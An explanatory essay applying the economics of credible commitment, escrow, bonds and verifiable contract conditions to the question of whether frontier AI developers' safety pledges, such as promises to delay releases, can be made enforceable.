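# Credible commitment through escrow and public conditions, and whether AI developers' safety pledges can be made verifiable

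## Why a sincere promise may not be believed

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because, when the time comes, the promisor will either have an interest in keeping it or be unable to break it. Economists and scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why some bargains fail even though both sides want them. Escrow is one way to make a promise credible without anyone having to trust the promisor. An independent third party holds an asset and releases it according to conditions the parties set in advance. Since 2023, the idea has also become relevant to AI, because the companies that build the most capable systems have begun to publish safety pledges, which started out as voluntary statements with little outside enforcement.

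Suppose a developer announces that it will delay its next model if the model's safeguards are not ready. A year later the model works but its safeguards don't, and a rival is a few weeks from releasing something as good. Everyone at the company may have meant the promise, but will they keep it now? And what should a customer or a government have expected when the developer announced it?

Real pledges of this kind come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Frameworks typically contain if-then commitments.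 A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes their general form. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development if it needs time to put them in place. In the primer's main example, a model could guide a malicious novice through producing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could not yet stop users from getting such advice, or thieves from taking the model, should neither release the model nor store it. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic's framework had both, but two months later the company dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

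### What makes a promise credible

Suppose the pledge to delay release if safeguards are late wins the developer a $100 million government contract that it would not otherwise get. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance the safeguards will be late, in which case a delay would lose the developer $40 million in sales to its rival. On average the pledge costs $10 million and brings in $100 million, so a developer that fully intends to keep it does well to make it. Now suppose that a year later the safeguards are late, and the government has already signed and cannot withdraw. Delay would cost the developer $40 million and release would cost it nothing, so keeping the pledge is no longer its best plan.

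Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their cases, a government pledges a tax cut for investment, but once firms have invested, it can raise more revenue by withdrawing the cut. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) explains that even policymakers who fully share the public's aims may abandon their plan, because by then people have formed their expectations and acted on them. Managers at an AI company could likewise sincerely conclude that the public is better off with their model on the market than with a careless rival's model alone. The Carnegie Endowment primer anticipated this pressure, suggesting that early voluntary pledges might include an escape clause in case a developer outside the scheme comes close to building a more capable model.

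The economist Reinhard Selten devised a test of whether a promise is credible. The analyst starts with the last decision, works out what the person making it will then want to do, and reasons backwards from there. A promise is credible only if keeping it is rational at the moment of choice. Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for this work, and Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech*, described threats and promises that fail the test as empty. An outcome that passes is called "subgame perfect", a term from Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. It means that no player would want to depart from the plan at any later point, including points that the players never expect to reach.

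The pledge fails because, at the last step, the developer gains $40 million more from releasing than from delaying. A government that cares about late safeguards and reasons backwards from that choice will not sign. The developer loses too, because it forgoes a $100 million contract when it cannot bind itself to a promise that would have cost it $10 million on average.

Stronger wording won't make the pledge more believable, because a developer that plans to break it can publish the same text as one that plans to keep it. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure other countries about powerful AI, give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. Cheap talk can still be informative. Little, in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*,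 lists a common interest between speaker and listener among the reasons to believe a message, and a company that promises to fix a fault that is driving away its own customers is easy to believe. But the pledge to delay matters most when the two sides' interests diverge, and then the words alone carry little information.

People sometimes believe promises that fail Selten's test. Patell and Guest allow for this by defining a credible commitment as one that the other side believes, and they mention the stricter game-theoretic condition in a footnote. The stricter condition seems like the right one for deciding whether to rely on a safety pledge, since a developer can still break a widely believed pledge when the time comes to keep it.

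### Why losing a freedom can help

If the problem is that the developer remains free to release, it might gain by giving up some of that freedom. Schelling (1956) illustrates this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will go no higher. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim has become true, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

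The buyer in that example uses his loss of freedom against the seller. Someone who makes a binding promise also gives up freedom, but for the other party's benefit. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Without it, a corporation would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not enforce repayment. In Schelling's words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence. Both want the deal, but they may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding and not find one.

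Schelling also saw a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If everyone with a stake can negotiate together, they can agree to drop the penalty, so a forfeit is binding only to the extent that its holder resists renegotiation.

### Four kinds of cost

The $5,000 forfeit is one of several costs that a promisor can take on. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two that governments use. They can sink costs by spending money up front, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ both in when the promisor bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the promisor does later. Combining these properties gives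 four kinds of cost.

- **Sunk costs** fall due at once and never come back. The developer gives $60 million to a university on the day it makes the pledge.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later, whatever the promisor does. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. If the promisor can simply stop paying, the instalments are one more promise that needs something behind it.
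- **Tying hands** means accepting a cost that arises only on breach, such as a contractual penalty or the anger of voters.
- **Reducible costs** fall due at once, but the promisor can later recover some or all of the money through its conduct. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters: it pays now, and it recoups part of the expense in lower losses if it carries out its threat to fight.

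Patell and Guest reversed the last kind, so that a state recovers its money by holding back. Escrow works the same way, because the developer deposits $60 million with a third party and gets it back only if it keeps the pledge.

The table shows how each kind of cost applies on the day the safeguards are late. The amounts are in millions of dollars and include both the $60 million and the $40 million in sales that a delay would lose.

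| Cost taken on | When the developer pays | Result if it delays | Result if it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | −40 | 0 |
| Sunk | With the pledge | −100 | −60 |
| Instalment | Later, in any case | −100 | −60 |
| Tying hands | Later, only on breach | −40 | −60 |
| Reducible (escrow with full refund) | With the pledge, refunded if it delays | −40 | −60 |

Sunk and instalment costs make the developer poorer, but releasing is still worth $40 million more than delaying. With the other two, delaying is worth $20 million more, so the pledge now passes Selten's test.

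Tying hands and escrow give the same figures, but they differ in who holds the money when a promise is broken. With tied hands, someone must still collect the penalty, and by then the developer may contest the claim or be unable to pay. If the penalty is reputational, it depends on an audience that still cares. With escrow, the developer has already handed over the deposit. Patell and Guest make a similar point about states: reducible costs work even if voters don't want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and even if other countries have lost their leverage. They count such costs among the more promising signals but concede that escrow lies "well outside the standard policy repertoire."

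Quek tested experimentally how credible people found each of the four kinds of signal. All four improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. This is mildly encouraging for escrow, but it is unclear how far the result applies, because Quek built his account of reducible costs around threats to fight, and a signal can impress an observer without changing what the sender later does.

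### Removing the option

All four costs leave the developer able to release the model. Another approach is to make release impossible. Schelling mentioned the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff because no threat can make them open it. Patell and Guest call such arrangements foreclosure guarantees. For example, a developer might give an outside body a key without which the model cannot run. The commitment would then hold whether the delay cost $40 million or $4 billion.

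It is hard to show that the option is gone. For states, Patell and Guest note that an adversary would have to be confident about every AI system it knows of and confident that no secret ones exist, and the technology for checking either is immature. Similarly, a developer with a locked model could also have an unlocked copy.

The other objection is that binding rules are rigid. The Nobel Prize account of time inconsistency notes that they leave policymakers less able to respond to unexpected events, which is partly why later work on monetary policy favoured giving decisions to independent central banks. Safety pledges are at least as exposed to surprises. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned that many evaluations and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A developer that has put down a deposit can still release its model if it accepts the loss. This flexibility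 is useful if the condition was badly written, but it also lets the developer release a dangerous model.

### Doubts about intentions and doubts about the future

A government may doubt a developer's safety pledge because it suspects the developer doesn't mean it. It may also believe the developer entirely but worry about what the company will want, or who will run it, in a year. These doubts call for different remedies, and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observed that scholars of international relations had often confused them. The first is a problem of information, which a signal might solve, but the second would remain even if the government knew everything about the developer today.

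Sunk costs can address only doubt about intentions, and here they do it badly. A sincere developer expects to net $90 million from the pledge, which is the $100 million contract less an average delay cost of $10 million. An insincere one expects the full $100 million because it never plans to delay. The insincere developer would therefore pay more to be believed, and a price of $95 million would drive away only the sincere one. Patell and Guest reach the same result for a state that might gain overwhelming power from AI. An aggressive state has more to gain from seeming restrained than a restrained state does, so it will match any sunk cost and wait. Observers who find a large sunk cost persuasive, as people in Quek's experiments did, would be mistaken here.

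A large enough deposit mostly removes the need to judge intentions. With $60 million in escrow, the insincere developer also delays, because breaking the pledge would cost it $20 million more than keeping it.

Doubt about the future is harder to remove. Patell and Guest divide it into two problems. In a "type shift", the promisor's aims change because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. In a "power shift", the aims may stay the same while the stakes grow, so a sum that looks large today becomes trivial. A deposit works fairly well when a new chief executive takes over, since they will want the $60 million back as much as the old one did, but it works badly when the stakes grow. If the market expands until the same delay would lose the developer $400 million in sales, the developer would be $340 million better off releasing, even after forfeiting the deposit.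 The two sides would have had to foresee this when they chose the amount.

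## How escrow and bonds make breaking a promise costly

In the last example, $60 million in escrow was enough to make the developer delay because it was certain to lose the money if it released and certain to get it back if it didn't. With real deposits, neither outcome is certain. A breach may go unnoticed, and a company that kept its word may lose a dispute over whether it did. The company also can't use the money for anything else while it is in escrow. These problems determine how large a deposit has to be and whether anyone would agree to post it. It also matters whose money is at stake, since some bonds turn out to be backed by very little money.

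### What can stand behind a promise

A bond is a sum that someone forfeits if they, or the party the bond covers, break a promise. Construction clients often ask for a performance bond, which pays them if the builder doesn't finish the job. The builder could back this bond by placing its own cash in escrow. More often it buys a surety bond, paying a fee to an insurer or similar firm, called the surety, which promises to pay the client if the builder defaults.

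The surety usually has a right to recover its payout from the builder, but a builder that has just defaulted may have nothing left. The surety therefore has reason to examine the builder's accounts and past work before it signs, and to demand collateral or refuse if it doesn't like what it finds. This means a client who knows nothing about construction can learn something about the builder from a surety's willingness to sign. A surety bond compensates the promisee, but because the promisor has put up little of its own money, the bond deters the promisor only to the extent that the surety can collect from it afterwards or other sureties will turn it away.

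In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson used the term "hostages" for a broader group of arrangements, in which one party stakes something of value on a deal and loses some or all of it if the deal breaks down. The hostage is often an investment that would be worth much less outside the relationship, and nobody has to hold it. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives the example of an employer who pays to train an employee who might then leave for a better offer. The employee could sign a contract to repay part of the cost if he quits early. He could also buy a house near the job, so that quitting would mean moving again. The house is worth nothing to the employer, but it gives the employee a reason to stay.

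A hostage works only if it is valuable to the person who gave it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as a guarantee of an agreement with John, then moved his army elsewhere. John used the time to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen came back, demanded surrender and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen had overestimated what William was worth to John. He also couldn't bring himself to kill the boy, so even a hostage John valued more would have been of little use to him.

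A self-bond is a company's promise to pay if it fails to perform, with no money set aside, so it is closer to an unsecured debt than to a deposit. At the other extreme, the parties can lock a deposit in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) and pays out according to coded conditions. No holder can then steal the money, and the promisor can't persuade anyone to return it. But the program can act only on information it receives in a form it can process, so for most promises someone still has to report what happened.

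### How large the deposit has to be

Call the deposit D and the promisor's gain from breaking the promise G. Let p be the chance that the promisor forfeits the deposit if it breaks the promise, and q the chance that it wrongly forfeits the deposit after keeping it. A promisor that keeps its word expects to lose qD. One that breaks its word gains G and expects to lose pD, which leaves it with G − pD. Keeping the promise is at least as good when −qD ≥ G − pD, which rearranges to

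(p − q)D ≥ G.

How strongly a deposit deters breach depends on the gap between p, the chance of losing it after a breach, and q, the chance of losing it after complying, so a high p is not enough. If an adjudicator couldn't tell compliance from breach and took the deposit half the time either way, p and q would both be 0.5, and no deposit, however large, would give the promisor a reason to comply.

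The promisor also has to be willing to post the money. Let c be the cost of tying up each dollar for the life of the pledge, and V the net value of being believed, meaning what the promisor gains from the other side's trust minus what it expects keeping the promise to cost. A promisor that intends to comply should post the deposit if

V ≥ (q + c)D.

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, and has posted a deposit against doing so. Suppose also that it has a 90 percent chance of forfeiting the deposit if it releases early and a 2 percent chance of losing it unfairly if it waits, and that tying up the money costs 10 cents per dollar. To deter early release, the deposit must be at least $2 billion divided by 0.88, the difference between the two probabilities, or about $2.27 billion. Posting it costs the developer about $227 million for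 the use of the money and $45 million for the risk of wrongful forfeiture, so being believed must be worth at least $270 million or so to the developer.

So the developer has to raise $2.27 billion, but it doesn't expect to spend most of it. Posting the smallest sufficient deposit costs G(q + c)/(p − q), here about 14 percent of the gain from breaking the promise. The table shows the effect of changing one of the numbers, with amounts in billions of dollars.

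| Case | G | p | q | c | Smallest deposit | Cost of posting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.27 | 0.27 |
| More wrongful forfeitures | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Money tied up for twice as long | 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.27 | 0.50 |
| Breach twice as profitable | 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 4.55 | 0.55 |

Wrongful forfeiture accounts for only a small share of the starting cost, but raising its probability, q, from 2 to 10 percent nearly doubles the cost of posting the deposit, even though the deposit itself grows by only a tenth. The required deposit also grows as p, the probability that a broken promise leads to forfeiture, falls. This is a serious problem for pledges about tests that outsiders cannot see.

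The earlier example still holds after these corrections. With the same values of p, q and c, releasing would gain the developer $40 million but raise its expected loss from the $60 million deposit by $52.8 million. Posting the deposit would cost it $7.2 million, less than the $90 million it expected to net from the pledge.

The deposit also has an upper limit. If being believed were worth $1 billion in the starting example, the developer would refuse any deposit above about $8.3 billion, so the parties could agree on any deposit between $2.27 billion and that limit. Raub reaches the same conclusion from a game in which one person decides whether to trust another. In the simplest version, a promisor loses the hostage only by abusing trust, and posting it is free. The hostage must then be worth more than the gain from abuse, but it can be arbitrarily large. Raub finds the lack of an upper limit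 implausible, because real contracts to repay training costs usually cover only part of the money. In a richer version, where things can also go wrong through bad luck, such as an employee falling ill, a promisor will refuse to post a hostage that is too valuable.

Besides lost interest, Raub's costs of posting a hostage include a lawyer who may be needed to monitor the arrangement, the risk that the other side keeps the hostage, and less room for the promisor to react if circumstances change. These costs also determine whether the promisee can learn anything about the promisor's character from a deposit. In Raub's model, reliable people can set themselves apart by posting a hostage only if it costs them less than it costs unreliable people. Buying the house can set a reliable employee apart, because an employee who expects outside offers weakens his bargaining position with the next employer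 by settling down. Cash in escrow probably doesn't distinguish developers this way, since tying up the money costs sincere and insincere ones about the same.

The calculation assumes that someone knows G. The developer may have a good idea of what an early release is worth, but it has an incentive to understate the figure, so the promisee will have to base D on an outside estimate. Leaving a margin for error is sensible, but each extra dollar deposited costs 12 cents in the starting example.

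### Who agrees to post a deposit

Much of the field evidence on voluntary deposits comes from people trying to quit smoking. An individual with an addiction is a poor proxy for a company with a board and lawyers, but these trials are randomised, put real money at stake, and test both whether deposits change behaviour and whether people will accept them.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes an experiment with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank offered a savings account to 781 smokers chosen at random from a sample of 2,000. The account paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Clients could open it with 50 pesos, about $1, and a collector visited most of them each week for further deposits. After six months, clients were due to take a urine test for traces of nicotine. They got all their money back if they passed,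 but it went to charity if they failed or didn't take the test.

Only 83 people signed, 11 percent of those who received the offer. They put in about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and 54 of the 83 failed the test. Still, in a surprise test at 12 months, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which 9 to 15 percent passed. (The ranges reflect different assumptions about people the bank couldn't test.) Because the comparison includes people who turned the offer down, determined smokers choosing to sign up can't explain the difference. But the deposit may not explain all of it either, since most clients also had a weekly visit from someone who would notice if they smelled of smoke.

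Clients who passed the six-month test had almost 1,080 pesos in their accounts on average, compared with 277 for those who failed. Larger deposits may have made clients more likely to pass, or clients who were already failing may have stopped paying in. The trial can't separate these explanations because clients chose their own deposits.

The trial also gives some idea of p and q in practice. According to the manufacturer, the test strip correctly identified about 97 percent of users and cleared about 97 percent of non-users. In the bank's own pilot, it produced one false positive among 18 people who said they didn't smoke, and it missed many more smokers than the manufacturer's figure implied. The timing was a bigger weakness, because the bank arranged the six-month test up to four weeks ahead and a smoker could pass by abstaining for as little as a few days. The chance of forfeiture could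 then be close to zero even after months of smoking, however accurate the strip. A developer that knew the date of an evaluation might prepare for it in much the same way.

A few strips turned blue, a colour outside the test's scale, probably because the people tested were taking a tuberculosis medicine. One of them was a client with money at stake, and the bank returned the deposit. A smart contract that paid out only on a reading of zero could not have returned it.

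Acceptance was also low outside the Philippines. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) assigned 2,538 employees of the US company CVS Caremark, and their relatives and friends, to usual care or one of four programmes. Two programmes offered rewards worth about $800 for giving up cigarettes for six months. The other two required a $150 deposit, which successful participants got back along with $650 in rewards. Ninety percent of the people assigned to rewards accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of those assigned to deposits. As a result, the reward programmes did better overall, with 15.7 percent of people staying off cigarettes for six months, compared with 10.2 percent in the deposit groups and 6 percent with usual care.

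Deposits seem to have worked better than rewards for people willing to make them. Halpern and colleagues estimated that, among the 13.7 percent who would have accepted either kind of programme, the success rate was 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits. The confidence interval is wide, from 3.1 to 22.8 points, and the estimate depends on how likely these people were to quit anyway. Their odds of quitting anyway were estimated at about nine times those of people who would accept only rewards. If the true ratio were above 12.5, the advantage of deposits would no longer be statistically significant.

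Many people may have declined the chance to turn $150 into $800 because they feared losing the money, but they may also have judged their prospects correctly. Leaving aside the smaller payments for quitting briefly, risking $150 to gain $650 was a good bet only for someone with at least a 19 percent chance of lasting six months, and even in the reward groups fewer people than that succeeded. The condition for posting a deposit, V ≥ (q + c)D, assumes that the promisor can keep the promise if it chooses to. Smokers can't be sure that they are able to quit. A developer can be fairly sure that it is able to delay a release, but much less sure that nobody will ever misuse its model, so a deposit suits a pledge to delay a release much better than a pledge to prevent misuse.

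The size and source of the money also affect acceptance. In a trial reported in *Financial incentives and deposit contracts to promote HIV retesting in Uganda* (2021), 14 percent of participants made a deposit when it was twice what they had just received for coming to the clinic. In an earlier pilot, where the deposit was no larger than the payment, more than 90 percent did. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein responded to the CVS trial by suggesting research on whether a smaller deposit would attract more people and still work as well. He thought rewards were better if nobody could find a way to get people to enrol. However, a deposit smaller than G/(p − q) no longer covers the gain from breaking the promise.

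Alternatively, the promisor can pledge money they don't yet have. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, offered low-income smokers in Connecticut up to $300 for quitting and using support services. They invited 59 of them to pledge in advance to deposit some of whatever they earned, and 26 agreed. A separate group could make that choice only after earning the money, and none of the six people who qualified chose to deposit any. Six people is a very small sample, and so few participants quit that most of the pledged deposits never received any money, so the trial can't show whether such deposits help people stay off cigarettes. It does suggest that people find it easier to give up future income than cash in hand. Construction clients similarly hold back part of each payment until the building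 is finished, and a government could do the same in a contract with an AI developer.

### Who holds the deposit and who receives it

A promisee that holds the deposit can refuse to return it, and a promisor that foresees this may not post it. If the promisor holds the deposit, it is only a self-bond. An independent holder avoids both problems if it is solvent and the promisor's other creditors can't reach the money. It also helps if the holder can't renegotiate, as the third party in Schelling's house sale could.

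The choice of recipient is harder, because it affects both p and q. Giving forfeited money to the promisee softens the loss from a breach, and Raub notes that in experiments this compensation has a strong effect on trust and cooperation. His model also implies that when there is a high risk of things going wrong through nobody's fault, the promisee won't rely on the promise without some compensation. A promisee with a claim to the money will also look hard for breaches, which raises p. But if it would gain more from the forfeit than from the promised conduct, it may invent a breach or even provoke one. Williamson called this danger of hostages the expropriation hazard. The employee's house doesn't create it, because the employer has no use for the house.

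In one of their deposit programmes, Halpern and colleagues put strangers into groups of six. At each check, the members who were still not smoking shared everyone's deposits, plus matching money, so each member gained when another relapsed. The researchers described the members to one another accurately but anonymously, so that they would feel the competition but could not undermine each other's attempts. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, know who their rivals are. If one company's deposit went to its rivals, they would have a reason to attack its safeguards.

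Sending the money to a charity, or destroying it, removes that motive. But it also leaves nobody with a financial reason to report a breach, and it encourages the promisor and promisee to settle quietly, since both can do better by splitting the money between them. A possible compromise is to give a modest share to whoever proves a breach and the rest to an uninvolved party, with an adjudicator who gains nothing from either ruling.

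The deposit also stops deterring a breach once the promisor gets it back. Of the 29 Philippine smokers who passed the test at six months, 15 failed the surprise test at 12 months. One woman who had relapsed told Giné and colleagues that fear of losing her savings had kept her from smoking while the programme lasted. The holder should therefore keep the money at least until the temptation has passed and there has been time to discover any breach. Holding the money that long is expensive, as the table shows, so it can make sense to return it in stages as the risk falls.

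### Mine bonds with and without money behind them

US coal mining is a long-running example of most of these choices. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, before a company starts digging, it must post a bond large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't. The company would gain roughly the cost of restoration by walking away, so the rule sets D close to G. An open pit is hard to hide, which keeps p high. The regulator receives a forfeited bond but has to spend it on the site, so it has little to gain from a false accusation.

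The company also gets the bond back in stages. It can recover up to 60 percent after filling and regrading the land, and more once plants have taken hold. It gets the rest only at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry regions, because land that looks restored may not stay that way.

The act's weak point was an exception that lets regulators accept a self-bond from a company with a record of solvency and continuous operation, if it passes financial tests set by federal rules. Some of the largest coal producers qualified and avoided the cost of sureties and collateral. Then the coal market collapsed. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy that April. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds.

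In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to find other backing, but Alpha entered bankruptcy first. The state then had to negotiate alongside other creditors. It settled for priority claims of $61 million against Alpha's $411 million in Wyoming self-bonds and $75 million against Arch's $486 million, about 15% of each.

The mines largely kept operating, and as the companies reorganised, they or their successors replaced most of the self-bonds with surety bonds and other backing. But for months the promise to restore the land depended on companies that couldn't pay their existing debts. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that lawmakers consider abolishing self-bonds for coal mines.

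A self-bond fails when the promisee needs it, because the conditions that tempt a company to abandon its promise also leave it unable to pay. If a $2.27 billion self-bond were worth only 15 cents on the dollar, the promisee could count on about $0.34 billion. The deterrent might be weaker still, since shareholders whose stake is already worthless lose nothing more when the company forfeits the bond. An AI developer that was falling behind and running out of cash would have the strongest reason to release a model early and the least to lose from promising to pay for it later. Sureties are a better solution, but a surety that backed several companies in one industry could face all their defaults at once.

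### When a penalty becomes a price

In the inequality, the deposit adds to whatever already keeps the promisor honest. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case in which a penalty seems to have replaced the existing motive. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but the contract didn't specify what would happen if they were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time) for parents who came ten or more minutes late.

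Late pick-ups at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the average over the last four weeks was about 19. At the four centres that never had a fine, late pick-ups fell slightly over the same period.

The best-known explanation is that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service that parents could buy, and a cheap one at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Suppose a parent values an extra half hour at 12 shekels but would feel 15 shekels' worth of embarrassment at being late. Without a fine, she comes on time. If paying a 10-shekel fine removes the embarrassment, she comes late and is 2 shekels better off.

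Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what the parents learned from the fine. Before it, a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as excluding the child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still had no reason to expect anything worse.

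Later evidence casts doubt on whether this happens often. In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) asked people in online surveys about the day-care situation and a similar one about reporting income for tax. Respondents predicted that they would be late less and evade less tax if they faced fines, and the effect vanished when the fines were removed. The researchers found very little sign that fines displaced social motives. A significant limitation is that the surveys measured predictions about imagined situations, whereas the original finding concerned what parents actually did.

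In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began charging parents for late pick-ups at its 32 children's leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 percent. They point to several differences from Haifa. The town consulted parents before introducing the charge, and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff rather than by cost. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child. Because the town introduced all of these together, and the comparison is between one year and the next, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

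Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought that a very large fine might well have kept every parent on time. A deposit that satisfies (p − q)D ≥ G works even if it displaces the promisor's conscience and concern for reputation, because it doesn't depend on them. The danger is a deposit that is too small. A developer may already hesitate to break a safety pledge because staff might resign or a regulator might react. If forfeiting $60 million came to look like full payment for the breach, that hesitation could fade, and the deposit would have made a breach more likely for a developer with $2 billion to gain. The threat of exclusion in Asnières suggests a partial remedy, which is to make clear from the start that other consequences can follow forfeiture. A pledge could state, for example, that losing the deposit doesn't entitle the developer to keep the model on the market.

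## What makes a condition checkable by outsiders

The forfeiture condition is the stated event that makes the promisor lose its deposit. The gap between p, the chance of forfeiture after a breach, and q, the chance of forfeiture after compliance, depends heavily on this condition. Suppose the developer loses its $60 million if it releases a model whose safeguards are "inadequate". It releases the model, the government objects, and each side hires experts who support its position. The escrow agent has no good way to decide which experts are right, so the gap is small.

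### Knowing something and proving it

Economists call a fact observable if the promisee can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to the third party that decides on forfeiture, such as a court or escrow agent. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, used this distinction to help explain why one firm might buy another instead of signing a contract with it. In their model, two managers run firms that depend on each other, and each sees what the other invests in the relationship. But part of that investment may be effort, such as the work of setting up a well-run firm, which neither can prove in court.

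Suppose one manager promises to spend the year getting a new plant ready but goes home at noon most days. The other manager knows this, and he knows that she knows. In court, however, he would produce a diary full of meetings, and she would have only her word against his. A bonus for hard work would be pointless, because he would claim it whether or not he had worked hard.

Some facts are easy to prove but missing from the contract. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities and it is hard to say in advance what "pure" should mean. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. A laboratory could measure it, but the contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine may be within its rights to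 deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce. Safety pledges have the same problem, because "adequate safeguards" is as open-ended as "pure coal". They are also hard for outsiders to check, because much of the evidence about safeguards is in the developer's own files.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole devised a way to make shared knowledge provable, at least in theory. Suppose the mine's true cost is $40 a tonne, the power plant knows this, and the price depends on the cost that the mine reports. If the mine reports $50, the contract lets the plant challenge that figure by naming $40. The mine must then pay a large fine to a third party and choose whether to supply coal at $45. It would profit from this only if its cost were below $45, so accepting shows that it lied, and the plant collects the fine. If the mine refuses, the plant must pay a fine too, which discourages false challenges.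 A mine that anticipates this will report the truth in the first place.

Hart knows of nobody who has used such a scheme, and Hart and Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership* takes its absence as a sign that the standard theory may be missing something important. Hart's explanation is that people aren't fully rational. He also notes that the scheme may break down if the two sides' knowledge differs even slightly. That objection seems decisive for safety pledges, because the challenger has to know the truth already, and a government or customer usually doesn't know what a developer's tests found.

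### Four tests for a forfeiture condition

Before anyone posts a deposit, the two sides can ask four questions about a draft condition.

1. Have they fixed it in advance, so that neither can adjust it after seeing how things turned out?
2. Can an adjudicator answer it yes or no?
3. Does the evidence come from anyone besides the promisor?
4. Does satisfying the letter of the condition achieve its purpose?

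One vague word can make a yes-or-no answer impossible. In June 2026, bettors had staked $345 million on an Iran peace deal at Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The rules required "permanent" peace, and the bettors disagreed about whether an interim agreement qualified (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

The question about purpose is included because a promisor can comply grudgingly. Hart and Moore distinguish "perfunctory" from "consummate" performance. In their model, a court can force a seller to deliver the bare minimum but can't detect or punish a seller who withholds the extra care the buyer hoped for.

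### Five conditions, from easy to hard

The table applies the four tests to conditions that a pledge about AI might use. Conditions further down are harder to check but closer to what the promisee cares about.

| Condition | Fixed in advance | Yes or no | Outside evidence | Letter achieves purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a report by a date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poorly, since the report may be empty |
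| Audited profits pass a threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, from auditors | Mostly, if the parties close the loopholes |
| Training compute stays below a limit | Yes | Only with detailed counting rules | Some, but imprecise | Less well as training methods improve |
| Safeguards are "adequate" | No | No | Little | Yes, if someone judges correctly |
| Risk is "low" | No | No | Little | Yes, if someone estimates correctly |

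If the condition is that a developer publish a report by 1 March, anyone with a web browser can check whether it did. But the developer could publish a vague report and still keep its deposit. The parties could list what the report must contain, such as the result of each of ten named tests. An outsider could then check that all ten results are there, but not whether they are true.

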